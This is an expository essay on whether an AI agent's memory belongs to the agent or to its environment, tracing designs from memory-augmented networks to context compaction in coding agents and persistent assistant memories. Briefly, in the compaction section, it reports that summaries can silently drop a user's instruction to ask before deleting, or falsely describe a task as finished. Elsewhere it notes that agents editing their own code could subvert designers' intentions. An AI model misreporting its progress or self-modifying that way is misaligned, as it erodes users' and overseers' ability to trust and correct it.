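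The researchers expected standard policy-search methods to struggle with this memory. The policy has to learn what to store and how to use it at the same time, guided only by overall task performance, and neither is useful without the other. The researchers also cited evidence that such methods were hard to scale beyond a few hundred parameters. They tested one of these methods, reward-weighted regression, with the memory. It found no effective policy for either of two robot-arm tasks, and in a simple navigation task it succeeded from only one of four starting positions.

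Their own method, guided policy search, trains the neural network to imitate simple controllers. Each controller learns to solve the task from one starting situation, with access to the full physical state, and chooses both the robot's movements and the memory's contents. The network learns to reproduce both from its observations alone. A penalty for disagreement between the controllers and the network pushes the controllers towards memory contents that lead the network to the right action. The controllers plan ahead using a fitted model of how the state changes, so poor performance late in the task can affect what they store early on. The method does not pass gradients through time inside the network.

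One task was to put a peg into one of two holes. The robot received the target hole's position only at the first step and couldn't move until the second. The policy with memory learned to use both holes. A network without memory always chose the same hole, and an LSTM moved to a point between them. The LSTM was also trained with guided policy search, and the researchers chose the best of several settings. It's hard to know how much further tuning would have helped.

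After succeeding with restricted memories, Toro Icarte and colleagues blamed the earlier failures of ordinary reinforcement learning on the type of memory. They tested binary memories but not continuous ones, so this explanation is less certain for Zhang's robots than for the cart.

The equivalence is a problem for the strict training-signal test. Suppose two laboratories produce the same network, with identical weights, one by backpropagation through time and the other by guided policy search. The test puts the memory inside the first laboratory's agent and outside the second's, even though the trained systems behave identically. The test seems a poor guide to what the finished system is, because it describes how the system was trained.

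If the test accepted any learning signal that credits a write with later reward, Zhang's memory would count as part of the agent, but so would far too much else. The score-function estimator credits an email with its consequences in exactly the way it credits a note, so the customer's inbox would also belong to the agent. Even the strict version of the test has this problem in principle, because engineers can pass gradients through a differentiable simulation of a robot's surroundings, and nobody would conclude that the simulated floor is part of the robot.

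### Where gradients stop in older designs

The clearest case of a network trained through its memory is the design in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), which couples a neural network to a bank of memory slots. The network spreads its attention over all the slots instead of picking one, so a small change in attention makes a small change in what it reads or writes. The system can therefore learn simple procedures such as copying and sorting by gradient descent from examples alone. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) explains that the design's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, writes by partly erasing a slot and then adding new content.

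Spreading attention over the whole memory makes each access slower as the memory grows. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore built a version that reads and writes at one position on a tape. At each step the network moves one place left, moves one place right or stays. The Reinforce algorithm trains these moves, and backpropagation trains the values that the network writes. A strict gradient test would therefore place the memory's contents inside the agent but the choice of where to put them outside it.

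Zaremba and Sutskever call the part that learns the "controller" and everything it works with an "interface," whether or not gradients can pass through it. The original machine's differentiable memory is an interface, as are databases and search engines. In their terms, passing gradients through a memory is a way for a tool to help train the controller.

The discrete version proved hard to train. An LSTM controller learned two of five simple tasks, such as copying a sequence, while a controller with built-in shortcuts for copying symbols learned all five. One task required the network to store a sequence as it read forwards and then output it in reverse. Without a curriculum that started with short sequences, the system learned to handle only sequences of about five symbols. Sampling the writes gives the right gradient on average, but that may help little when most early attempts earn no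 reward.

For language models, the main reason to stop gradients has been to save computing resources. *Transformer-XL* divides a long text into segments and lets the model look back at stored internal results from the previous segment. According to Google Research's blog post about the system, these results stay fixed while the model processes the next segment. This is another case of truncated backpropagation, because errors in the second segment can improve how the model uses the stored results, but no gradient goes back to the computation that produced them. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) describes a design that instead passes a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next and lets gradients pass back through them.

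*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) extended the stored text to as many as 262,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model reads a document 512 tokens at a time and, for each token, adds an entry to an external memory. Each entry consists of a key vector, used to find it, and a value vector, which holds its content. One layer of the network retrieves the 32 entries whose keys best match each new token. Software clears the memory before the next document.

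No gradients pass into this memory, and Wu and colleagues call this critical to making it so large. If gradients did pass into it, training would have to recompute every stored key and value with the current parameters at every step. Keeping the old entries takes much less computation, but they become stale as the parameters change. Wu and colleagues reduced this effect by rescaling keys and queries to a standard size. Adding a memory of 8,192 tokens to the basic model lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.20 to 14.42 on a collection of long web pages. Most of the attention units in the layer with the memory came to use it almost exclusively.

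In this design, software adds every entry automatically, so the model doesn't decide what to write. Training still shapes the entries indirectly. The model also uses the parameters that produce them to attend to nearby text, and training adjusts those parameters based on errors there. An entry can be useful 100,000 tokens later even though training never adjusted the parameters for that use.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model reads from its memory but doesn't write to it. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) answers questions using 21 million 100-word passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One network, the passage encoder, turns each passage into a vector for the index. Another, the question encoder, turns the question into a vector that is used to retrieve the closest passages. A language model then writes the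 answer. Training adjusts the question encoder and the language model to make correct answers more likely, but leaves the passage encoder and the index fixed.

*Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) describes a version that trains the passage encoder too. Under the strict test, the passages' vectors would then be part of the agent, while the text of Wikipedia would remain outside it. That may fairly describe what training can change, but it's an odd way to divide a memory.

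### Memories that learn while in use

Recent designs make the question harder because the memory itself is a neural network that keeps learning after training ends. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a language model with a memory of this kind. Its contents are the weights M of a small network, which the model changes as it reads. For each new piece of input x_t, the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

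ℓ(M; x_t) = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

The update then has two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient is large when the memory predicts the value badly, so surprising input changes the memory most. The coefficient η_t controls how much of the recent surprise carries over, θ_t controls the effect of the new input, and α_t controls forgetting. At α_t = 1, the old contents disappear. The model reads the memory by running the small network on a query without changing its weights.

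*Federated Nested Learning* (2026) gives a simpler version in which the memory is a matrix S and each write is S_t = S_{t−1} + η(v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ. For an example with single numbers, let the key k for a customer be 1, the value v be 1 for email and −1 for telephone, and η be 0.5. If S starts at 0, one mention of email raises it to 0.5 and a second raises it to 0.75. If the customer then asks for telephone calls, S falls to −0.125. The paper describes inference, the ordinary running of a model, as a kind of high-frequency training.

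Such a system uses two gradients. The inner one changes the memory during use to store the current pair. The outer one comes from ordinary training and adjusts the rest of the model, including the parameters that produce keys and values. Those parameters affect the output through what the memory stores, so the outer gradient has to flow through the memory's updates to train them. Titans therefore passes the strict test. Although each inner update serves only to store the current pair, outer training can shape the inner rule to store what will help with predictions much later in the text.

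Later work varies how far the gradients reach. In *GradMem* (2026), the memory is a short set of vectors placed before the model's input. The system writes them once for each context, taking several gradient steps to help the model reconstruct that context. Outer training sends gradients through the whole model and all of those steps. In *MoNe* (2026), each layer updates its own memory with a gradient that passes through no other layer, which saves computation. The main model stays frozen. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the approach to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded experience.

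It is less clear how much these memories learn on their own. *Titans Revisited* (2025) tested a reimplementation on language, recommendation and forecasting tasks. The memory recovered some of the information lost by splitting input into chunks, but when the rest of the model was frozen, updating the memory did not produce meaningful learning during use. A likely explanation is that the rest of the model has to learn how to use what the memory contains.

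The view that memory belongs to the agent fits Titans better than it fits a text file. A write in Titans changes weights inside the network, which is self-modification in a fairly literal sense, whereas saving a note leaves an assistant's parameters unchanged. However, a formula updates Titans' memory automatically after every piece of input, not in response to an output from the model.

How far ahead the memory is trained to be useful still depends on what outer training covers. Suppose a company kept a Titans memory from one customer session to the next. If every training sequence covered a single session, the model would learn to store what helps within that session, and would keep information useful in the next one only by chance. Outer training on sequences that covered both sessions could also reward the model for storing information that helps later, such as the customer's preference.

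## Coding agents that summarise their own context

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it finishes a task. The program around the model, usually called the harness, carries out each command and adds the result to the model's context. On a long task, the accumulated text fills the context window. Many harnesses then use context compaction, which replaces most of the text with a summary so that the run can continue.

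In many systems, the model writes the summary itself and works from it for the rest of the task. The summary is plain text, like the note about a customer's preference, but the model uses it within the same run. Training can therefore cover both writing the summary and its effect on the rest of the task.

Compaction is common. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens served, and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

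### From trigger to continuation

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, set out the procedure in detail because they train models to carry it out. They write the context after t steps as

h_t = (s, u, z_1, …, z_t)

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's request, and each z is one output from the model together with the result that came back. The harness triggers compaction when the remaining space, C − |h_t|, falls below a threshold. In their experiments the context budget C was 64,000 or 80,000 tokens and the threshold was 10,240.

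The harness then appends a fixed instruction asking for a summary and listing what to include, such as the user's requests, the files examined or changed, the errors met and the work still to do. After the model writes the summary S_t, the harness builds a new context from the system prompt, a template containing S_t, and the last two steps word for word. The model continues from there. If the context fills up again, the next summary must be based on the previous one, because the original text is no longer in the context.

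The summary is the model's output and then its input. In a sense this is true of everything a language model writes, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. The context window already works as a memory that the model keeps adding to, and compaction replaces nearly everything in it with a summary. A run with compaction resembles a recurrent policy whose hidden state is a page of text that changes only a few times per task.

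Li and colleagues' formula for the rebuilt context has no separate term for the user's request u. Once the opening steps are gone, the request remains only in the summary, which may be why the summary instruction repeats the original task and requires every user message to be included. Other designs keep the request outside the summary. In ReSum, a 2025 method for search agents, the agent resumes from the summary plus the original question, according to *ACM* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context. Satish and colleagues always keep the system prompt and the task instruction word for word.

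Even this protects only the opening request. Suppose an hour into the work, the user tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. If the next summary omits that instruction, the agent no longer has it, but the user has no reason to think anything changed.

### Who can read or change the compacted state

Companies differ in how much of the compacted state they show to developers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's servers can compact the context once it passes a threshold set by the developer. The server returns an encrypted item, which the developer's application sends back with the next request. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Some of the context can stay readable, and an example in OpenAI's API reference keeps the user's message in plain text beside the encrypted item. OpenAI tells developers who request compaction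 through a separate endpoint to pass the result on without pruning it.

Anthropic lets developers shape the summary and choose when it is made. AWS's *Compaction*, a page for people using Claude through Amazon's cloud, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Developers can replace the standard summary prompt and have the run pause once the summary is complete. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns word for word. In Anthropic's example code, the developer's program triggers compaction, for instance after a set number of support tickets. Developers can also run their own summariser, which gives them complete control of the text.

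Users may see less of compaction than developers do. *Session Compaction*, by benbrandt, proposes an addition to the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to other software. The addition would let an agent report each compaction and optionally display the summary it kept. The existing protocol can already report how full the context is.

Under the control test, encryption is a reason to count the state as part of the agent. Nobody else can rewrite an encrypted item, and retrieval cannot fail, because the whole item goes into the next context. But the model doesn't decide when compaction happens, and a developer can leave the item out of the next request. A practical drawback of encryption is that developers can't read the item to check whether an instruction survived.

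Some agents can also save information to files outside their context. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, starts compaction at 90% of the context window by default. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first warns it to save what it needs, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The files can remain after the run ends, when the summary is normally lost.

### Composer's summaries share the task's reward

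Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own coding model, Composer, to summarise. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a loop much like the one above. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length, and then the harness inserts a request for a summary. The model gets some space to think before it writes the summary. The new context contains the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

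During reinforcement learning, one attempt at a task can consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model produced during the attempt. Training therefore makes both the code and the summaries from successful attempts more likely, and those from failed attempts less likely. This is the score-function method applied to a very long action, so no gradient has to pass through the text. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) traces the technique to the previous model, Composer 1.5.

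Cassano and Rush compared trained summaries with a carefully tuned prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced compacted contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote about 1,000 tokens. Cursor says Composer's summaries halved the error from compaction in tests that triggered it at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The benchmark is internal to Cursor, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The technical report repeats the claim of lower error but doesn't give the 50% figure.

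One published summary comes from a task in which Composer worked for 170 turns on making the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary includes file paths, the simulator's unusual system-call numbers, errors already fixed and a crash that remained. Its last list of problems is labelled as work "for the next assistant".

That heading suits the environment framing, in which a summary is a message left for whoever reads it. In CompactionRL, the model is also told to write a text from which "the next model" can continue. But a model with the same parameters writes and reads the summary, and the wording may just be a habit from training data. However, Cursor's rule would have rewarded the summary just as much if a different model had picked up the Doom task and finished it.

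### How CompactionRL assigns credit

CompactionRL also trains the work and the summaries on one final reward, which depends on whether the task was done correctly. Li and colleagues chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a measure designed by hand might miss the details that matter later. They use PPO, which minimises

L = −(1/|M|) Σ min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

M is the set of all tokens the model wrote, both while working and while summarising. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Clipping ρ limits how far one update can move the policy.

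The sum runs over tokens so that a run doesn't count more just because it was split into more segments. A run with three compactions has seven segments, four of work and three of summary. If training averaged over segments, this run would count seven times as heavily as a run with no compaction, and a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of work. When Li and colleagues removed the averaging over tokens, the larger of their two models fell from 66.4% to 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, barely above its 59.8% before training.

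To estimate the advantage, a second network called the critic predicts the final reward from the current context x. Its prediction is V(x). The surprise at each token is

δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)

and the advantage adds up this surprise and all the later ones, with less weight on the more distant:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Li and colleagues set γ to 1, so a late reward counts as much as an early one. As in the cart's SARSA algorithm, λ controls how much training relies on actual outcomes rather than predictions. They set it to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the response in tokens. For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 1 − 1/15,000.

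The difficulty comes from processing each segment separately. The simplest method assigns the full final reward to the end of every segment, as though the task had finished there. A summary written 20,000 tokens before the task ended therefore gets credit as if the task had succeeded immediately afterwards.

CompactionRL corrects this by multiplying the advantages in each segment by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. This discounts the final reward according to its distance from the segment. With λ at 1 − 1/15,000 and N at 20,000, the factor is about 0.26. Without the correction, the larger model's score fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

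Li and colleagues call the correction an approximation, and an example with made-up numbers shows what it misses. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 just before the last token of a summary, and at 0.7 once the harness has rebuilt the context. The estimate stays at 0.7 until the task ends 20,000 tokens later. The last token of the summary then gets these advantages.

| Method | Task succeeds | Task fails |
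|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of each segment | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| CompactionRL's correction | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Exact calculation over the whole run | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The exact calculation treats compaction as another step from an old context to a new one, so the summary immediately gets credit for the rise in the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. A good summary can get slight credit this way when the later work fails. The correction, by contrast, only shrinks the update and never changes its direction. Li and colleagues accept this limitation because an exact calculation would need results from later segments before it could handle earlier ones, which would prevent training from processing segments in parallel.

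Neither the simple method nor the corrected one makes the model myopic with respect to a segment, because the reward still depends on the finished task. An agent that cares only about the current episode can therefore summarise carefully, as long as the episode spans its compactions. If a rule rewarded each segment only for what happened inside it, a summary's segment would get no reward, because a summary solves nothing by itself. The model would then have no more reason to summarise well than the assistant trained on session 1 alone had to save its note.

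SUPO (Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares whole attempts at the same task and gives every segment of an attempt the same credit, so credit does not depend on distance. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes SUPO's policy as writing its own summaries and learning to do so alongside tool use. Li and colleagues built a version of SUPO for coding, which scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.6 points below CompactionRL. CompactionRL also has a critic that judges individual tokens, so the treatment of distance is not the only difference between the two.

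*ECHO* (2026) describes a more selective approach than folding the past into one summary. The agent keeps its latest three turns and selects up to eight older ones, each linked to the turn it came from. Training can then assign credit to the turns it selected. This is a little like the O memory, where the policy chooses which observations to keep.

### Training the summary or only the work

Li and colleagues trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and a larger one based on GLM-4.5-Air. In one version of the training, compaction happened as usual but they masked the summaries, leaving the summary tokens out of the loss. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with compaction switched on in every test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

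| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries masked | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Training with and without the mask comes close to an experimental comparison of the two framings. Masking makes the summary equivalent to a command's output, which comes from outside and which the model must learn to use, whereas training without the mask treats the summary as something the model itself did.

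Training the summaries helped in all four comparisons, but more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified. It added 7.8 and 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, where masked training had achieved almost nothing. On SWE-bench Verified it added 1.5 and 1.9 points, little more than the variation between repeated tests, and most of the overall gain came from learning to work with summaries at all. Li and colleagues used only 200 of the SWE-bench tasks. According to Cursor's technical report, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory, though this matters less when comparing versions of one model.

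The mask doesn't hold the summaries fixed. The same parameters write code and summaries, so training on the work changes the summaries as a side effect. With the mask they became shorter as training went on, and without it they became longer and more detailed. (Composer's trained summaries were much shorter than those of its baseline, so reward on the final task doesn't push length in one direction.)

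The experiment is also limited in what it can show about whether the summary belongs to the agent or its environment. Reinforcement learning trains actions, so someone who considers the summary part of the environment would still expect training the agent to write summaries to help. The result is evidence that writing the summary is a decision worth training, which is consistent with both views.

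Learning to read summaries matters too. Reinforcement learning without compaction raised Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.3% to 52.5% when the model had a single context window. With compaction, the same trained model scored 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5%. *ReSum* (2025) reports a similar failure for search agents, whose gains from standard training did not carry over to runs with summaries. The larger GLM model, however, kept some of its gains.

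Li and colleagues' compaction-trained model scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with compaction and 61.8% with an uncompressed window of 160,000 tokens, although in theory a policy that sees the whole history can always do at least as well as one that sees a summary. Part of the reason may be that three compactions allow up to 320,000 tokens of work in total. The model had also adapted to the kind of input it was trained on. A model trained with the long window scored 64.0% in it, between the first model's two scores.

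### When another model writes the summary

Li and colleagues also kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working model and changed only the summariser, without any training. On SWE-bench Verified, Flash solved 49.0% of tasks with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. Switching to Qwen3.5-27B's summaries helped almost as much as CompactionRL's training, which raised Flash's score to 56.0%.

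This is awkward for the agent framing. If the summary is part of the agent's state, then either the agent includes two models from different companies or one company's model is rewriting the state of another's. The environment framing fits more easily, because Flash just receives text that something else wrote. But it implies that a summary stops being the agent's action as soon as a different model writes it, even though the text plays the same part in the run.

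ReSum was designed with a separate summariser. The official summariser isn't public, so *ContextPilot* reproduced the method using Qwen3-30B-A3B instead. This substitution suggests that a summariser can be only loosely attached to an agent.

A summariser can even be trained without reference to any agent's success. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a model with only 2 billion parameters to compress the histories of other agents. They split each history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of them. A second, frozen model tried to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the text still visible. A third model scored the result for recall (how much of the original it recovered) and precision (how much of the reconstruction was correct). The reward was

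average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

where 0.1 was the weight that worked best. A longer summary makes reconstruction easier, so without the penalty the summariser could do well by copying almost everything.

In tests with one agent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SumOne beat the agent's own summaries on both main benchmarks.

| What the agent works from | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSearchQA |
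|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| SumOne's summaries | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| The agent's own summaries | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Summaries from the 2B model before training | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Recent text only | 0.46 | 0.16 |

DeepSearchQA tests web research, and its scores combine precision and recall. On SWE-bench Verified, a task cost about $0.07 with SumOne and $0.29 with the full history. In this comparison, the agent wrote its own summaries without training. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on each kind of task, its summaries scored slightly higher than SumOne's on web research (0.57 against 0.55) and lower on software (0.65 against 0.68). They don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so these small gaps are hard to interpret.

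SumOne's reward depends only on what happened before the summary, so the summariser is as myopic as a writer of memories could be. Its summaries are still useful for later work, which makes useful notes weak evidence that their writer was optimising for the future. That inference would be stronger in CompactionRL, where the final reward shaped the summaries.

The writer need not be a neural network either. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, keep the language model fixed and search for a short program φ that updates the agent's state at every step:

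s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The new state depends on the old state, the latest observation and the previous action. According to the paper, this has the same form as a recurrent network's hidden-state update, except that anyone can read the program. Using this state reduced the model's input by up to 71% in one simulated world and up to 57% in another, with no systematic loss of success. The model reads the state but doesn't choose what goes into it, and affects it only through its ordinary actions. The state therefore belongs outside the agent by the control test, even though it looks like internal memory in its function.

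### What summaries lose and what they get wrong

Satish and colleagues compared 65 ways of compressing context in nearly 35,000 runs with three models. They varied how and when the harness removed text, and how much, but kept the rest of the agent the same. No model was trained to write the summaries, which usually came from the model doing the task.

With one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, summarising the history lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 11.0 percentage points. Replacing old command outputs with a short placeholder used about as many tokens as summarising and barely affected success. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, 11 of 12 policies lowered success by between 5 and 13 points. Two policies with similar overall scores could also solve different tasks, so an average doesn't show which failed tasks an agent could have solved with its full history.

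These results measure success, not which facts the summaries lost. Li and colleagues assessed the summaries more directly by having Claude Opus 5 score them from 0 to 5 on 79 of the SWE-bench tasks. CompactionRL's summaries averaged 3.52, against 3.30 for the model trained without compaction (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.42). Both models scored highest on preserving the task's requirements (4.00 against 3.67) and lowest on helping the later work, where training with compaction made little difference (3.15 against 3.05).

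Some of the poor summaries were false as well as incomplete. They gave the wrong cause for a failed test, presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or described the task as finished when the code still broke an explicit requirement. In one run, a test failed because of a database problem and later passed, but the summary by the model trained without compaction recorded the failure as current. After compaction, the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

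This is the same kind of mistake as the false "force off" record in the gravity domain. Clearing old command outputs avoids it, as the O memory did, because clearing can remove facts but not add false ones. This may partly explain why clearing did so much better in Satish and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, although their experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of false statements from those of missing ones.

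## Assistants with a memory store that outlives the conversation

Unlike a coding agent's summary, which usually disappears when the run ends, a deployed assistant's memory store remains after the conversation, and people and programs can change it before the next one begins.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that many later ones build on. It borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a small working memory and a large disk so that a computer seems to have more memory than it does. In MemGPT, the context window is the small memory, called main context, and everything stored elsewhere is external context.

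Main context has three parts: fixed instructions on how the model's memory works, a block of working text that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. The working text holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. Outside the context window, one database stores all past messages and another stores any text the model chooses to archive.

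The model moves text between these places by writing function calls, which software checks and carries out. When the window is nearly full, the software warns the model to save anything important. Once the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages from the queue and updates the summary. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

Packer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 questions about earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full text.

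"External" here means outside the context window, so the databases may still be part of the agent. Packer and colleagues describe MemGPT as searching "its own memory", so they treat its databases as outside the language model but inside the larger system.

### One fact, from conversation to deletion

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the general cycle with two operations:

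c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Before session t, the retrieval operation ρ uses the user's request x_t to select text c_t from the store M_{t−1}. After the session, the update operation U uses the session record τ_t to change the store. Each operation has several steps, and Acme Corp's preference for email could get lost or distorted at any of them.

The first step is extraction, which means deciding what to save. In some systems the assistant does this during the conversation, and in others separate software does it afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections, project decisions, and places to find outside information. According to Anthropic, it skips anything it could work out from the code. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that a user who chooses Python for one prototype hasn't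 expressed a permanent preference. Similarly, a system might record that a customer prefers email when the customer only wrote "email me about this one."

If Acme later switches to telephone calls, Claude can use the memory tool to request that new text replace the old. Anthropic tells developers to return an error if the old text doesn't appear word for word in the file or appears more than once. A second copy of the preference in the file can therefore block the correction until Claude makes a more specific request.

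The store then needs an index. Claude Code keeps one as a text file, ideally with one line per memory, and puts the details in separate files. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index load at the start of a conversation, whichever limit comes first. If Claude writes a longer index, the software saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it. Until Claude does, it won't see a note about Acme on line 201 at the start of a conversation, even though the note is on the disk.

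Many other stores index entries by vectors, as the Wikipedia system described earlier did. A common measure of the similarity between the request's vector q and an entry's vector e is

similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

and the software returns the k entries that score highest. Some systems also consider other things. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a game world, combines relevance with recency and importance. Suppose a store adds these three scores, each between 0 and 1, and returns one entry. A ten-month-old note about Acme's preference scores 0.9 for relevance, 0.5 for importance and 0.1 for recency, a total of 1.5. Yesterday's note about an Acme invoice scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, a total of 1.8, so the store returns the invoice note instead.

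A memory can be retrieved with or without a decision by the model. Strands Agents' *Memory*, the documentation for an agent-building kit, calls the first method recall, in which the agent searches the store with a tool, and the second injection, in which software adds relevant entries to the prompt before the model runs. Either way, the entry reaches the model as text in its context. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as context, not "enforced configuration", so Claude may fail to follow them. Blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides requires a separate mechanism.

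Deleting a fact can be hard because it may exist in several places. To remove it from ChatGPT's memory, a user must delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. OpenAI says the user should also remove it from the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. A "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Under the agent framing, somebody has to decide which of these copies belong to the agent. The connected apps can include the user's Gmail account, which few people would consider part of ChatGPT.

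### Internal and external actions

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) provides detailed terms for the view that memory belongs to the agent. External actions affect the outside world, such as controlling a robot, talking to a person or using a website. Internal actions affect the agent's memories, and they are retrieval (reading from long-term memory), reasoning (updating short-term working memory) and learning (writing to long-term memory). In this scheme, saving Acme's preference is learning, and emailing Acme is an external action.

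"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" divides an agent's long-term memory into records of experience, knowledge about the world, and procedures. The procedures include the agent's code and the language model's weights, so a saved note and the weights are both memory. According to the paper, changing procedures is much riskier than changing the other kinds of memory, because it could introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. For a shop assistant, the paper recommends letting the agent write to its customer records but only read the stock list and its own code.

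"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" acknowledges that the boundary between agent and environment is less clear for digital agents than for robots or people. Its main example is a Wikipedia database, which could be an internal memory or an external environment. It proposes deciding such cases by controllability and coupling.

If controllability is the test, the live Wikipedia is outside the agent, because other users may change it unexpectedly. An offline copy that only the agent may write to can count as internal memory. By the same test, running code in the agent's own virtual environment is part of its reasoning, while running it on an outside machine, which may have security flaws, is an external action.

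This requirement is weaker than Sutton and Barto's, which counts something as part of the agent only if the agent can change it arbitrarily. Sumers and colleagues seem more concerned with whether anyone else can change it. The two views classify a frozen copy of Wikipedia that nobody can edit differently. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, it is part of the environment because the agent has no control over it, but Sumers and colleagues describe such read-only collections as the agent's semantic memory.

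Coupling concerns whether two components were designed for each other and depend on each other. Sumers and colleagues apply it to a system in which one prompt proposes ideas and another evaluates them. If neither is much use without the other, they are best seen as parts of one agent. If each is useful on its own, it may be better to see two agents. (Philosophers use a related idea to argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind.)

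Sumers and colleagues don't explain what to do when the criteria conflict, and they add that practitioners may choose any framing that is consistent and useful for their work.

### Four stores under the two criteria

Memex, a system for long tasks, has a private store that comes close to passing both tests. In *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent moves old tool outputs and notes into a database and leaves a short summary in its context. The summary lists a label for each stored item, which the agent uses to retrieve it. Nobody else needs to write to the database, and the labels mean little without the summary that describes them. A private file of customer preferences is just as controllable but less tightly coupled, because a human salesperson could use it equally well.

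A memory that the user can edit fails the controllability test. A ChatGPT user can correct the memory summary between conversations, and the assistant will then work from text it didn't write. But the summary is fairly tightly coupled to the assistant, since OpenAI designed it to personalise ChatGPT's responses. The controllability and coupling criteria therefore conflict over one of the most common kinds of memory.

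Coding agents often read an instruction file kept with a project's code. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and it might tell the agent which tests to run before saving its work. Team members share it through version control, so anyone who can change the project's code can usually change the instructions too. Claude can draft the file or add to it on request. Another such file, AGENTS.md, can serve several companies' coding agents, so it is only loosely coupled to any one of them. Both criteria place AGENTS.md outside the agent.

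Yet instruction files can affect behaviour more than an agent's private notes do. Claude Code normally loads the project's main CLAUDE.md in full at the start of every session and rereads it from disk after context compaction, while most of the agent's own notes stay on disk until Claude decides to open them. How strongly a text influences the agent therefore doesn't reliably show whether these criteria assign it to the agent or to the environment.

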